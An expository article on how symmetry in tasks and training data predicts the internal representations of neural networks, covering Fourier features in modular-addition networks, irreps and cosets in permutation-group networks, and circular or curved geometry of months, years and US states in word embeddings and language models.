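# Predicting what neural networks learn from symmetry: evidence from language and vision models

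## Symmetry, Fourier modes and what a symmetry hypothesis predicts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so researchers have to study a trained network to learn how it works. Interpretability is the field that does this, and most of its findings began as observations that researchers explained later.

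A symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged, as a quarter turn leaves a square unchanged. If a network's task or training data has a symmetry, researchers can sometimes use mathematics to predict the form of the network's internal representation before examining the network. Such a prediction is called a symmetry hypothesis. It came true in small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 10 + 5 = 3). Language, music and photographs are harder, because their symmetries are approximate or unknown.

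### Groups and what they act on

A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. The twelve rotations of a clock face by multiples of 30° form a group because one rotation followed by another gives a rotation in the same set, the rotation by 0° changes nothing, and every rotation has an inverse in the set that undoes it. The only other requirement in the formal definition is associativity, which means that the result of three transformations in sequence doesn't depend on which neighbouring pair one combines first.

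*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses a smaller example, the four quarter turns of a square. It shows that they form the same group as the numbers 0 to 3 under addition modulo 4. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° correspond to 0, 1, 2 and 3, and combining rotations corresponds to adding the numbers. Likewise, the clock's twelve rotations form the same group as the calendar's twelve shifts. A theorem about rotations can apply to words because only the way the elements combine matters.

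A group action specifies what each element does to some particular collection of things. Quarter turns act on the corners of a square by moving each corner to the next. They also act on photographs, by rotating the grid of pixels. Given an action, a function can respect the symmetry in two ways:

- It is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output alone, f(g·x) = f(x). A face recogniser with this property gives the same name to a portrait whichever way up it is.
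- It is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output to match, f(g·x) = g·f(x). A program that outlines the dog in a photograph should have this property: shift the photograph ten pixels to the left and the outline should shift ten pixels to the left.

Symmetry hypotheses about internal representations mostly concern equivariance rather than invariance. An invariant representation of the months would be the same for every month, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

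Which transformations count as symmetries depends on the problem. The survey *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts microscope slides with road signs. A tissue sample can lie either way up under the lens, so its mirror image is equally valid, but reflecting a road sign may change its meaning.

### Why shifts give waves

Four seasons are enough to show where the predictions come from. Suppose that someone measures how similar the seasons are, perhaps by how often their names occur near each other in text, and finds a similarity of 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposites. (These numbers are invented.)

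| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

This matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Similarity depends only on how many steps apart two seasons are, so the matrix has a shift symmetry, and moving every season forward by one leaves it unchanged.

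The eigenvectors of the matrix are the patterns over the seasons that it only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. *Geometric Deep Learning* points out that a matrix is circulant exactly when it commutes with the shift, meaning that shifting and then multiplying gives the same result as multiplying and then shifting. Every eigenvector of the shift is therefore also an eigenvector of the matrix, and the shift's eigenvectors are easy to find. Shifting one of them by one season multiplies it by some number c. Four shifts complete the year and return the original pattern, so c⁴ = 1, and c must be 1, −1, i or −i. The value 1 gives a constant pattern, and −1 gives one that alternates in sign. The eigenvectors for i and −i combine into two real patterns, a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year.

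| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

We can check one by hand. Multiplying the cosine pattern by the winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and multiplying it by the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the pattern comes back multiplied by 0.8.

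These patterns are the Fourier modes of a four-step cycle. For twelve months, the condition becomes c¹² = 1, and its solutions correspond to waves with zero to six whole cycles per year.

To turn the table into a shape, give each season a vector, chosen so that the inner product of any two vectors equals the similarity of the two seasons. The recipe is to scale each pattern to length one, multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue, and read off the coordinates. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the result that word embedding models, simple language models that learn one vector per word, do approximately this with co-occurrence statistics (how often pairs of words appear near each other, compared with chance). The constant pattern contributes the same coordinate to every season. Centring,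 which means subtracting the average vector, therefore removes it, and Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, prove that for any finite group it removes nothing else. Three coordinates remain:

| Season | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
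| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The four seasons lie in calendar order around a circle, forming a square when viewed from above. Winter and summer sit slightly higher than spring and autumn, so the overall shape is a saddle, often called a Pringle in the literature.

The symmetry determines the four patterns but not their eigenvalues, which depend on the invented similarities. If the two similarities were swapped, so that opposite seasons scored 0.5 and neighbours 0.2, the table would still be circulant with the same four patterns, but the waves would have eigenvalue 0.5 and the alternation 1.1. The most visible feature would then be two clumps, winter with summer and spring with autumn, and the circle would be a smaller effect. Shift symmetry therefore predicts a conspicuous circle only if similarity also falls off with distance, which is a separate fact about the data.

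Real statistics never obey a symmetry exactly, but the prediction still holds when the violations are small. The cosine and sine share the eigenvalue 0.8, so even a tiny disturbance can mix them. But if the disturbance is small compared with the gap between 0.8 and the other eigenvalues, it only slightly tilts the plane they span. The robust prediction is therefore a plane containing a circle, not two particular axes. Larger disturbances also mix modes with different eigenvalues, starting with those whose eigenvalues are closest.

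### Groups where order matters

Shifts around a cycle are convenient because their order makes no difference, but in many groups order matters. For example, turning a triangle by 120° and then flipping it puts the corners in different places than flipping it first. Capturing this requires a matrix for each transformation instead of a single number c, because the product of two matrices can depend on their order, unlike the product of two numbers.

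A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two transformations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. An irreducible representation, or irrep, does not split into smaller independent blocks. In the seasons example, the matrix was just the single number c, so the irreps of a cyclic group are its Fourier modes. The group of the triangle's six rotations and reflections has three irreps. One assigns 1 to every element, another assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections, and the third assigns each element the 2×2 matrix that rotates or reflects the plane.

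Storan and colleagues prove the general version of the seasons calculation. If a family of words has exactly one word for each element of a finite group, and the group's transformations leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, then the coordinates of the learned word vectors are entries of the irreps' matrices, each scaled by a number that depends on the text. A researcher who guesses the right group therefore has a short list of possible shapes, and the statistics of the text determine which are large enough to see.

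### Symmetry of the task, the data or the input

The word "symmetry" covers several different facts in this literature, and they support different predictions.

Task symmetry is a property of the function that the network must compute. In clock arithmetic, moving one of the inputs forward by an hour moves the right answer forward by an hour, whatever the training examples are. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of symmetry, without any data statistics, to prove that under certain conditions, if a network's output is invariant to a finite group, its weights recover the Fourier transform of that group, with an irrep in each unit up to a linear transformation. The conditions are fairly demanding. Roughly, two weight settings of equal size that compute the same function may differ only by a rotation-like change within each unit. The paper shows that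 the theorem covers some architectures, including single fully connected layers, but extends only partly to ordinary deep networks.

Data symmetry is a property of the training data's statistics. If January appears near February about as often as November appears near December, the text has a shift symmetry, even though the language model's training task doesn't involve shifting months. The calculation for the seasons then applies. The theorems of Karkada and colleagues and of Storan and colleagues are about this case.

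A task can have a symmetry that its data lack. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, give the example of baseballs, which appear in photographs at every angle, and coffee mugs, which mostly appear with the handle on the side. An upside-down mug is still a mug, so the naming task is symmetric under rotation even though the photographs are not. To measure asymmetry in a dataset, they train a classifier to distinguish original examples from randomly transformed copies. If the data are symmetric, the classifier cannot do better than 50%. They find that several standard datasets of molecules and three-dimensional shapes are far from symmetric under rotation, although a molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation. In other tasks, orientation helps determine the correct label. A rotated handwritten 6 looks very similar to a 9, so a network that ignores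 rotation would struggle to distinguish them.

Another kind of symmetry concerns transformations of the raw input, such as rotating or mirroring a picture, and whether the network's internals change in a matching way. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that the image classifier InceptionV1 has curve detectors in ten rotated copies, so rotating the image is roughly equivalent to reshuffling these neurons. Other families of neurons lacked some of the transformed copies. The finding does not show whether the task or the photographs produced the copies.

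### Present, explained or used

Finding the predicted circle in a network could support three claims of increasing strength: that the shape is present, that its cause is known, and that the network computes with it. Each claim needs different evidence.

To show presence, researchers look at activations, the numbers that a network computes internally for a given input. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, they usually read these from the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Such vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, so some tool has to reduce them to something that a person can inspect:

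- Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in order. For the seasons, the first two span the square and the third is the alternation.
- A linear probe is a linear function fitted to read some quantity, such as the number of the month, off the activations.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which helps when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

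Linear probes can easily mislead. The seasons are an extreme case because, with only four points in three dimensions, a linear probe can fit any four numbers, even random ones. A good fit means little unless the probe also succeeds on items left out of the fitting or beats a permutation null, which is the score the same method gets with shuffled labels.

A match between the theory and the observed shape isn't enough to identify the cause, because an explanation based on symmetry in the task and one based on symmetry in the data can predict the same circle. The natural test is to change the suspected cause, for instance by editing the training text, and see whether the shape changes as the theory predicts.

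Testing whether the network computes with the shape requires changing its activations and observing the effect. Patching replaces part of the activations from one input with those from another to test what that part causes. Steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction or curve to measure how the output changes.

A model can arrange concepts in a geometric shape without using that shape to compute. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but does not use the circle to work out which month is six months after August. Instead, it adds 8 and 6 in base 10, gets 14, and converts that to February.

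A model may arrange concepts in a circle without representing anything between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the same model's residual stream over many sentences for each day of the week, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and steered along it at constant speed in an early layer. Later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. The intermediate positions do not seem to represent time of day, which would be their most obvious meaning. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, about as far as an irrelevant phrase like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. These results are consistent with a strict reading of the symmetry hypothesis. The shifts of a seven-day week form a group with seven elements, so the hypothesis predicts where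 the seven points should lie but not the curve that the researchers drew through them.

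## Modular addition and finite groups: where the method worked

In modular addition, the inputs and answers are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the symmetry group is exactly the set of p shifts. The task is small enough for researchers to run the network on every possible input, so they have tested symmetry hypotheses more thoroughly here than anywhere else.

### Adding by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input did not indicate that 5 comes after 4. The network soon got every training pair right while failing on the others, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation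 "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights:

1. The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, stores the cosine and sine of the angle 2πkn/113 for the number n. This places the numbers around a circle. The network uses five such circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The middle layers combine the two inputs a and b into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They use the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
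3. For every candidate answer c, the last layer computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these scores over the five frequencies. The waves all peak together only at the right answer.

We can do this by hand for a clock face. To add 10 and 5 at frequency 1, we place them at 300° and 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so its angle is 90°, or three o'clock.

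One frequency isn't enough for the last step. At frequency 1, the wrong answers 2 and 4 score almost as well as 3, so a little noise could change the result. At frequency 5, each hour is a turn of 150°, and the same two answers score badly.

| Candidate answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 12 or 6 | 11 or 7 | 10 or 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
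| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1.

There is strong evidence that the real network computes this way. Five cosine waves explain 95% of the variance in its output scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimises), while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. The circles are Fourier modes of the cyclic group, as a symmetry hypothesis would predict, but Nanda and colleagues noticed the periodic patterns before they explained them.

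The result also holds when the inputs are images rather than abstract symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. The generator also forms periodic features and combines them using trigonometric identities.

### From rotations to matrices

The Fourier modes of a cyclic group are its irreps, so the natural guess is that a network trained on another group will use that group's irreps. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, turned this guess into an algorithm for any finite group. The network converts the inputs a and b into their matrices under an irrep ρ and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). When c = ab, this product is the identity matrix,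 which has the largest trace. For a rotation by an angle θ, the trace is 2 cos θ, so on a cyclic group the algorithm reduces to the one above.

They tested it on seven groups, using both transformers and simpler networks with one hidden layer. Their main example was S5, the group of all 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Apart from the trivial irrep, S5 has one irrep of size 1×1, two of size 4×4, two of size 5×5 and one of size 6×6. The 1×1 irrep, called the sign, assigns 1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. One of the 4×4 irreps, called the standard irrep, describes how the rearrangement moves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

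The embeddings of the network they studied most closely used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, one for the sign irrep and 16 for the entries of the standard irrep's matrices. The traces of these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and deleting the rest did not change the loss.

Representation theory gave the possible features but did not predict which of them a network would learn. Across 50 runs that differed only in their random starting weights, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often, the 5×5 irreps appeared less often and the 6×6 irrep never appeared. The number of irreps learned also varied. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of solutions (weak universality) but not the same solution (strong universality). They had expected networks to learn smaller irreps more often, which was only roughly true. For example, the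 second 4×4 irrep appeared less often than the standard one, although it is the same size and gives better performance for the same total weight.

### Two algorithms on the same circles

A network can use the predicted circles in more than one way, so finding them doesn't show which algorithm it runs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They call the first algorithm, which adds angles, "the clock" and the new one "the pizza".

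A pizza network averages the two input points. In the example above, 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5), so their midpoint is (−0.18, −0.18), inside the circle at an angle of 225°. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the line determines the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints of 10 and 4 and of 11 and 5 are both at the centre, although the sums are different.

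A network's scores show which algorithm it uses. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle, a clock network gives the candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). A pizza network multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network and found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Using its three main circles, this network was right 91.4% of the time, because each circle works for some input pairs where the others fail. A clock network with three circles was right 100% of the time.

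Because of the extra factor, a pizza network's scores only partly respect the task's symmetry, although its answers do respect it. When one input moves forward by one, a clock network's scores shift along with the right answer. A pizza network's scores shift too, but they also change in size because a − b has changed.

The architecture determines which of the two algorithms a network learns. The clock algorithm has to multiply the inputs together, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons (these replace negative values with zero). When Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced attention, they saw a sharp transition from clock to pizza, which came earlier in wider networks.

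Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34.31% of those with one layer passed the test for circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves. It is unclear how many of the networks that failed are real exceptions to the Fourier prediction, because the test requires the first four principal components to be almost pure waves. A network could fail if two frequencies had similar strength and the components mixed them.

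### Irreps or cosets

The disagreement went further for permutations, where two teams described different algorithms for the same kind of network on the same task. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on S5 and found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except for the 1×1 matrices of the sign representation.

Instead, they found neurons that test where items go. Suppose someone shuffles five cards twice, and we want to know whether the card that began in place 5 ends in place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place j, and the second moves the card in some place k to place 1, so the answer is yes exactly when j = k. One neuron in their account assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of k, assigns the opposite numbers to the values of j, and adds the two. The sum is zero exactly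 when j = k. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and ending places, and their answers together identify any of the 120 permutations.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the shuffles that leave place 5 alone. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset, such as the set of all shuffles that take place 5 to place 1. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and found that over 99% of the neurons had inputs that tended to be constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Functions that are constant on cosets also tend to be concentrated on a few irreps, so they considered the irreps a by-product. They supported this with interventions, one of which tested the coset account's implication that a neuron needs to detect only whether its input is zero. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, the networks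 kept perfect accuracy and had a lower loss, which the matrix account does not predict.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both teams had found part of the same structure. The standard irrep rotates and reflects four-dimensional space, and in doing so permutes five points. Each neuron's weights measure how far along a fixed direction the irrep sends one of these points. The weights are therefore built from the entries of one irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They are also constant on cosets, because all the permutations that send the point to the same place give the same value. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has both properties exactly when it has this form.

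Their account also explains the preference for one 4×4 irrep over the other. The smallest set of points that the standard irrep permutes has five members, while the smallest set for the other irrep has ten. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of points, so it takes 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the other. The size of the smallest set, unlike the size of the matrix, predicts how the irreps ranked by frequency in the earlier experiment.

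Wu and colleagues then applied an unusually strict test, based on the idea that a correct explanation of a network should make it possible to prove how accurate the network is without trying every input. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, bounds how far the real network can differ from it, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They ran it on 100 networks trained on S5. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed minimum was 0% for every network. The new explanation raised it to at least 95% for 45 of them, and the computation took about a third as long as checking every input. The minimum was still 0% for roughly half of the networks, many of which visibly deviated from the proposed circuit.

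A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, since the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. But the evidence from the interventions also looks weaker, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset account cannot describe and got results in the same direction. The dispute is therefore settled for about half of the networks on one group. In the other half, every neuron still has both properties that the earlier teams reported, but how the neurons combine is not fully understood.

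### Why training leads to irreps

Other weights would also solve these tasks, so something in training must favour Fourier modes. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives these modes by maximising the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score among the wrong answers. When training includes a very small penalty on large weights, the weights that minimise the loss have the largest margin for their size.

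The network has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their inputs. For modular addition, a neuron's contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies. Each term is a product of three amplitudes, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. The penalty limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. Suppose a neuron that uses the full limit on a single frequency gives a margin of 1. Splitting the squared amplitudes equally between two frequencies divides every amplitude by √2 and every product by 2.83, so the two terms add up to only 0.71. The best neuron therefore uses one frequency.

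The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, a training set that contains every pair, and a particular measure of weight size. Under these conditions, every frequency must also appear in the network. A version for other groups replaces frequencies with irreps, and its conditions hold for permutations of up to five objects.

That result describes the best possible weights, but training might not reach them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, analyse how training proceeds for an arbitrary finite group. Their network also has squaring neurons and is trained on the complete multiplication table, in an idealised process with infinitely small steps. They prove that, from a random start, each neuron ends up with a single non-trivial irrep (and its complex conjugate) with probability one. The proof covers an early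 stage in which the output scores are still small and only the directions of the weights change.

They also prove that a neuron's weight for an element g reduces to one number, uᵀρ(g)v, where u and v are fixed vectors, so the neuron doesn't keep the irrep's whole matrix. Wu and colleagues found this form in trained networks, but the theorem does not require the vectors to come from a small set of permuted points, the condition that produces the cosets. For groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, He and colleagues show that the irrep that is strongest in a neuron at the start suppresses the others exponentially fast. This would explain why the outcome changes with the random seed.

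The two theorems predict the type of feature a network learns better than the number of features. Both imply that a wide enough network for modular addition will contain every frequency, yet the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained used only five of the 56 available. That transformer had attention and ReLU neurons, and it was trained with a different weight penalty on only part of the addition table, so it doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem.

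Chance matters less when the inputs favour some irreps over others. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, trained networks to multiply a sequence of k elements, encoding each element as a rearranged copy of one fixed vector. They prove that a two-layer network with nearly zero starting weights learns one irrep at a time, in an order set by the Fourier transform of the encoding vector. As with the word statistics of the seasons, the data determine the ranking of patterns that come from the group. The width this network needs grows exponentially with k. The paper also constructs more efficient networks that use associativity, either by multiplying the elements one after another in k steps or by combining neighbouring pairs in about log k layers.

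One can also recover the group from the weights. When the theorem in *Harmonics of Learning* applies, the Fourier transform in an invariant network's weights contains a matrix for every group element, and multiplying these matrices gives the group's multiplication table. Marchetti and colleagues prove that one can recover the table without knowing the group, even if the network is only approximately invariant, provided the errors stay within certain bounds and the weights are nearly orthonormal. Small errors are tolerable because the table's entries are discrete. The researchers also trained a network for invariance and extracted the table from its weights. The method could in principle discover an unknown symmetry, but only in a network that is already nearly invariant to it.

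### Computing the destination before training

Predictions are most convincing when researchers make them before training the network, as Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) did for group tasks in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. If we multiply the first input by g on the left and the second by h on the right, the answer ab becomes g(ab)h. They prove that a subspace of the embedding space respects this two-sided symmetry only if it is made of complete irreps. To solve the task, the irreps must also distinguish all the group's elements. For S5, the smallest subspaces that qualify have 16 of the 120 dimensions, and there are exactly two, one for each 4×4 irrep.

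With ordinary training, the networks memorised the training pairs within 390 steps but took a median of 64,050 steps to generalise. When the researchers confined the embeddings to one of the predicted subspaces and changed nothing else, the median fell to 150 steps. The closer a network started to the subspace, the sooner it generalised. A curve fitted only to networks that started closer than usual predicted 63,158 steps for ordinary training, 1.4% below the measured median.

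They also ran the opposite experiment, confining embeddings to irreps that can't distinguish some of the elements. A network confined to the sign, for instance, can learn only whether the answer is an even or odd permutation, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 in 60. The networks' accuracy stopped at the calculated ceilings. No network could have exceeded them, so this is weaker evidence than the finding that unconstrained networks also moved towards the predicted subspace, long before their accuracy on unseen pairs rose. The mathematics didn't force them to do so, since gradient descent doesn't itself respect the symmetry.

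### What made the setting favourable

Four features of these experiments made the predictions unusually easy to state and test:

- **Exact symmetry.** The multiplication table has no exceptions, so nothing disturbs the modes.
- **A known group.** Researchers could write down the irreps in advance, and S5 has only 156 subgroups, few enough for Stander and colleagues to check each neuron against all of them.
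- **Fixed symbols.** Each symbol stood for the same group element in every example, so a network could store one vector for it. That is impossible if the symbols change meaning from one example to the next.
- **One task.** The weight penalty could remove whatever didn't help with the group operation. In a pretrained language model that does addition, the vector for a number also has to serve for dates, prices and page references.

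## Months, years and places: symmetry in word statistics

Karkada and colleagues looked for symmetry in the data, because ordinary text has no exact multiplication table behind it and the task of predicting the next word has no shift symmetry. They found that how often the names of two months appear near each other on Wikipedia depends mostly on the time between the months, and from this they derived the shape that word vectors should have. They then did the same for historical years and US states.

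### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts with a table of word pairs. Karkada and colleagues took the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia and counted every pair up to 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P(i, j) be the resulting probability of the pair i and j, and P(i) the probability of word i by itself. If words occurred independently, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from independence:

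M(i, j) = 2 × [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

An entry is 0 if the pair occurs as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if it occurs twice as often, and −2 if it never occurs. If the pair's frequency differs only moderately from chance, the entry is close to the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)), an older measure of word association called pointwise mutual information.

Word2vec, a word embedding model, adjusts its word vectors so that words which often occur together point in similar directions. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that this is approximately the same as making the inner product of each pair of word vectors as close as possible to M(i, j). With 25,000 words and perhaps 1,000 coordinates per word, the inner products can't match every entry of M. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation follows the recipe from the seasons example but keeps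 only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the strongest patterns in M become the main directions of the embedding. In their experiments, Karkada and colleagues applied this recipe directly to M instead of training word2vec.

### A loop for the months

The main assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that P(i, j) equals P(i)P(j) times a function of the distance between i and j in time or space. For the months, this makes the 12 × 12 block of M circulant, so its eigenvectors are Fourier modes.

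The real block comes close, with excess co-occurrence falling roughly exponentially as the interval between two months grows. The fit fails on the diagonal, which records how often a month appears near itself. But adding a constant along the diagonal raises every eigenvalue by the same amount, so the patterns and their order stay the same.

The exponential decay leads to a formula for the size of each wave. Represent the year as a line of length 2 with its ends joined, and let the excess decay as exp(−distance/s), where s is a number that one fits to the text. January is both three months before April and nine months after it, so the calculation adds up the contributions from every way round the year. A wave with n cycles per year then has the squared amplitude

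aₙ² = 2s / (1 + s²kₙ²), where kₙ = πn.

For illustration, take s = 1, which means that the excess falls by a factor of 2.7 over half a year.

| Cycles per year | kₙ | aₙ² | Radius compared with the main circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 0.184 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.28 | 0.049 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 9.42 | 0.022 | 0.35 |

Each wave comes as a cosine and a sine, which together trace a circle. The months go round the main circle once a year, round a circle about half as large twice a year, and so on. The main circle accounts for 59% of the total variance, so a plot of the first two principal components shows a ring. The higher waves are overtones of the main one, and they make the ring ripple through further dimensions. (The formula assumes a large number of evenly spaced words. For exactly twelve, the squared amplitudes are slightly larger: 0.189, 0.054 and 0.028.)

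The circle dominates only if the decay is slow enough. At s = 1, the squared amplitude of the one-cycle wave is 3.7 times that of the two-cycle wave. At s = 0.1, it would be only 1.27 times as large, and the months would look much less like a ring.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted ring in both word embeddings and the residual stream of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. They also treated dates such as "January 1" as single words and got a smooth loop of 365 points. Plotting one principal component against another gave the predicted Lissajous curves, the looping figures traced when one wave sets the horizontal position and another sets the vertical.

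The predicted overall size of the shapes is usually wrong. The simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The frequencies and the relative sizes of the waves still match.

May is an exception because it is also a common verb. Its word vector mixes the statistics of the month with those of the verb, so Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they computed the principal components. In Gemma, May also stays off the circle through all the layers when the input is just the name of the month. When the name follows the words "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer. A word embedding model can't make this correction because it has only one vector for each word.

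### Open curves for years, slow waves for states

Years don't wrap around. If the list starts at 1700, that year has neighbours on only one side, so the matrix is no longer circulant and the waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too. The formula for aₙ² stays the same, but the conditions at the two ends determine the values of kₙ. With s = 1, the first three values are 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91, or about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles over the whole period. Their squared amplitudes are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.08.

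The slowest wave puts the years roughly in order along one axis. The next wave is high in the middle of the period and low at both ends, which bends the line into a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples. Embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 follow these curves closely, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that their word statistics differ from those of neighbouring years, which breaks the symmetry slightly.

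For places, the distance is geographical. The 48 contiguous US states don't form a regular grid, so the eigenvectors have no simple formula. Karkada and colleagues computed them numerically from an artificial matrix whose entries decay exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map. The team found similar patterns in word embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole texts into vectors.

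This is weaker evidence than the match for months and years. The researchers chose the two parameters of the artificial matrix by eye, though the patterns hardly depend on them, and also judged the agreement by eye. They had to discard Gemma's first principal component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

### Are the years evenly spaced?

Translation symmetry implies that a gap of ten years has the same effect in any century. A different line of work casts doubt on this for at least one language model. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the days of the year or the hues of the colour wheel. They assume that nearby values have similar vectors and that, over short distances, cosine similarity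 falls in proportion to the square of the distance. Short steps through the concept then correspond to proportional steps along the curve of vectors. They add up these steps to prove that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept, however much the curve bends.

They tested this on dates, using an embedding model from OpenAI, and found a correlation of 0.97 between distances along the curve and distances in the calendar. For years, they used activations from GPT-2 that Engels and colleagues had isolated with a sparse autoencoder. The years from 1900 to 1999 lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. A logarithmic scale based on the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to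 1901.

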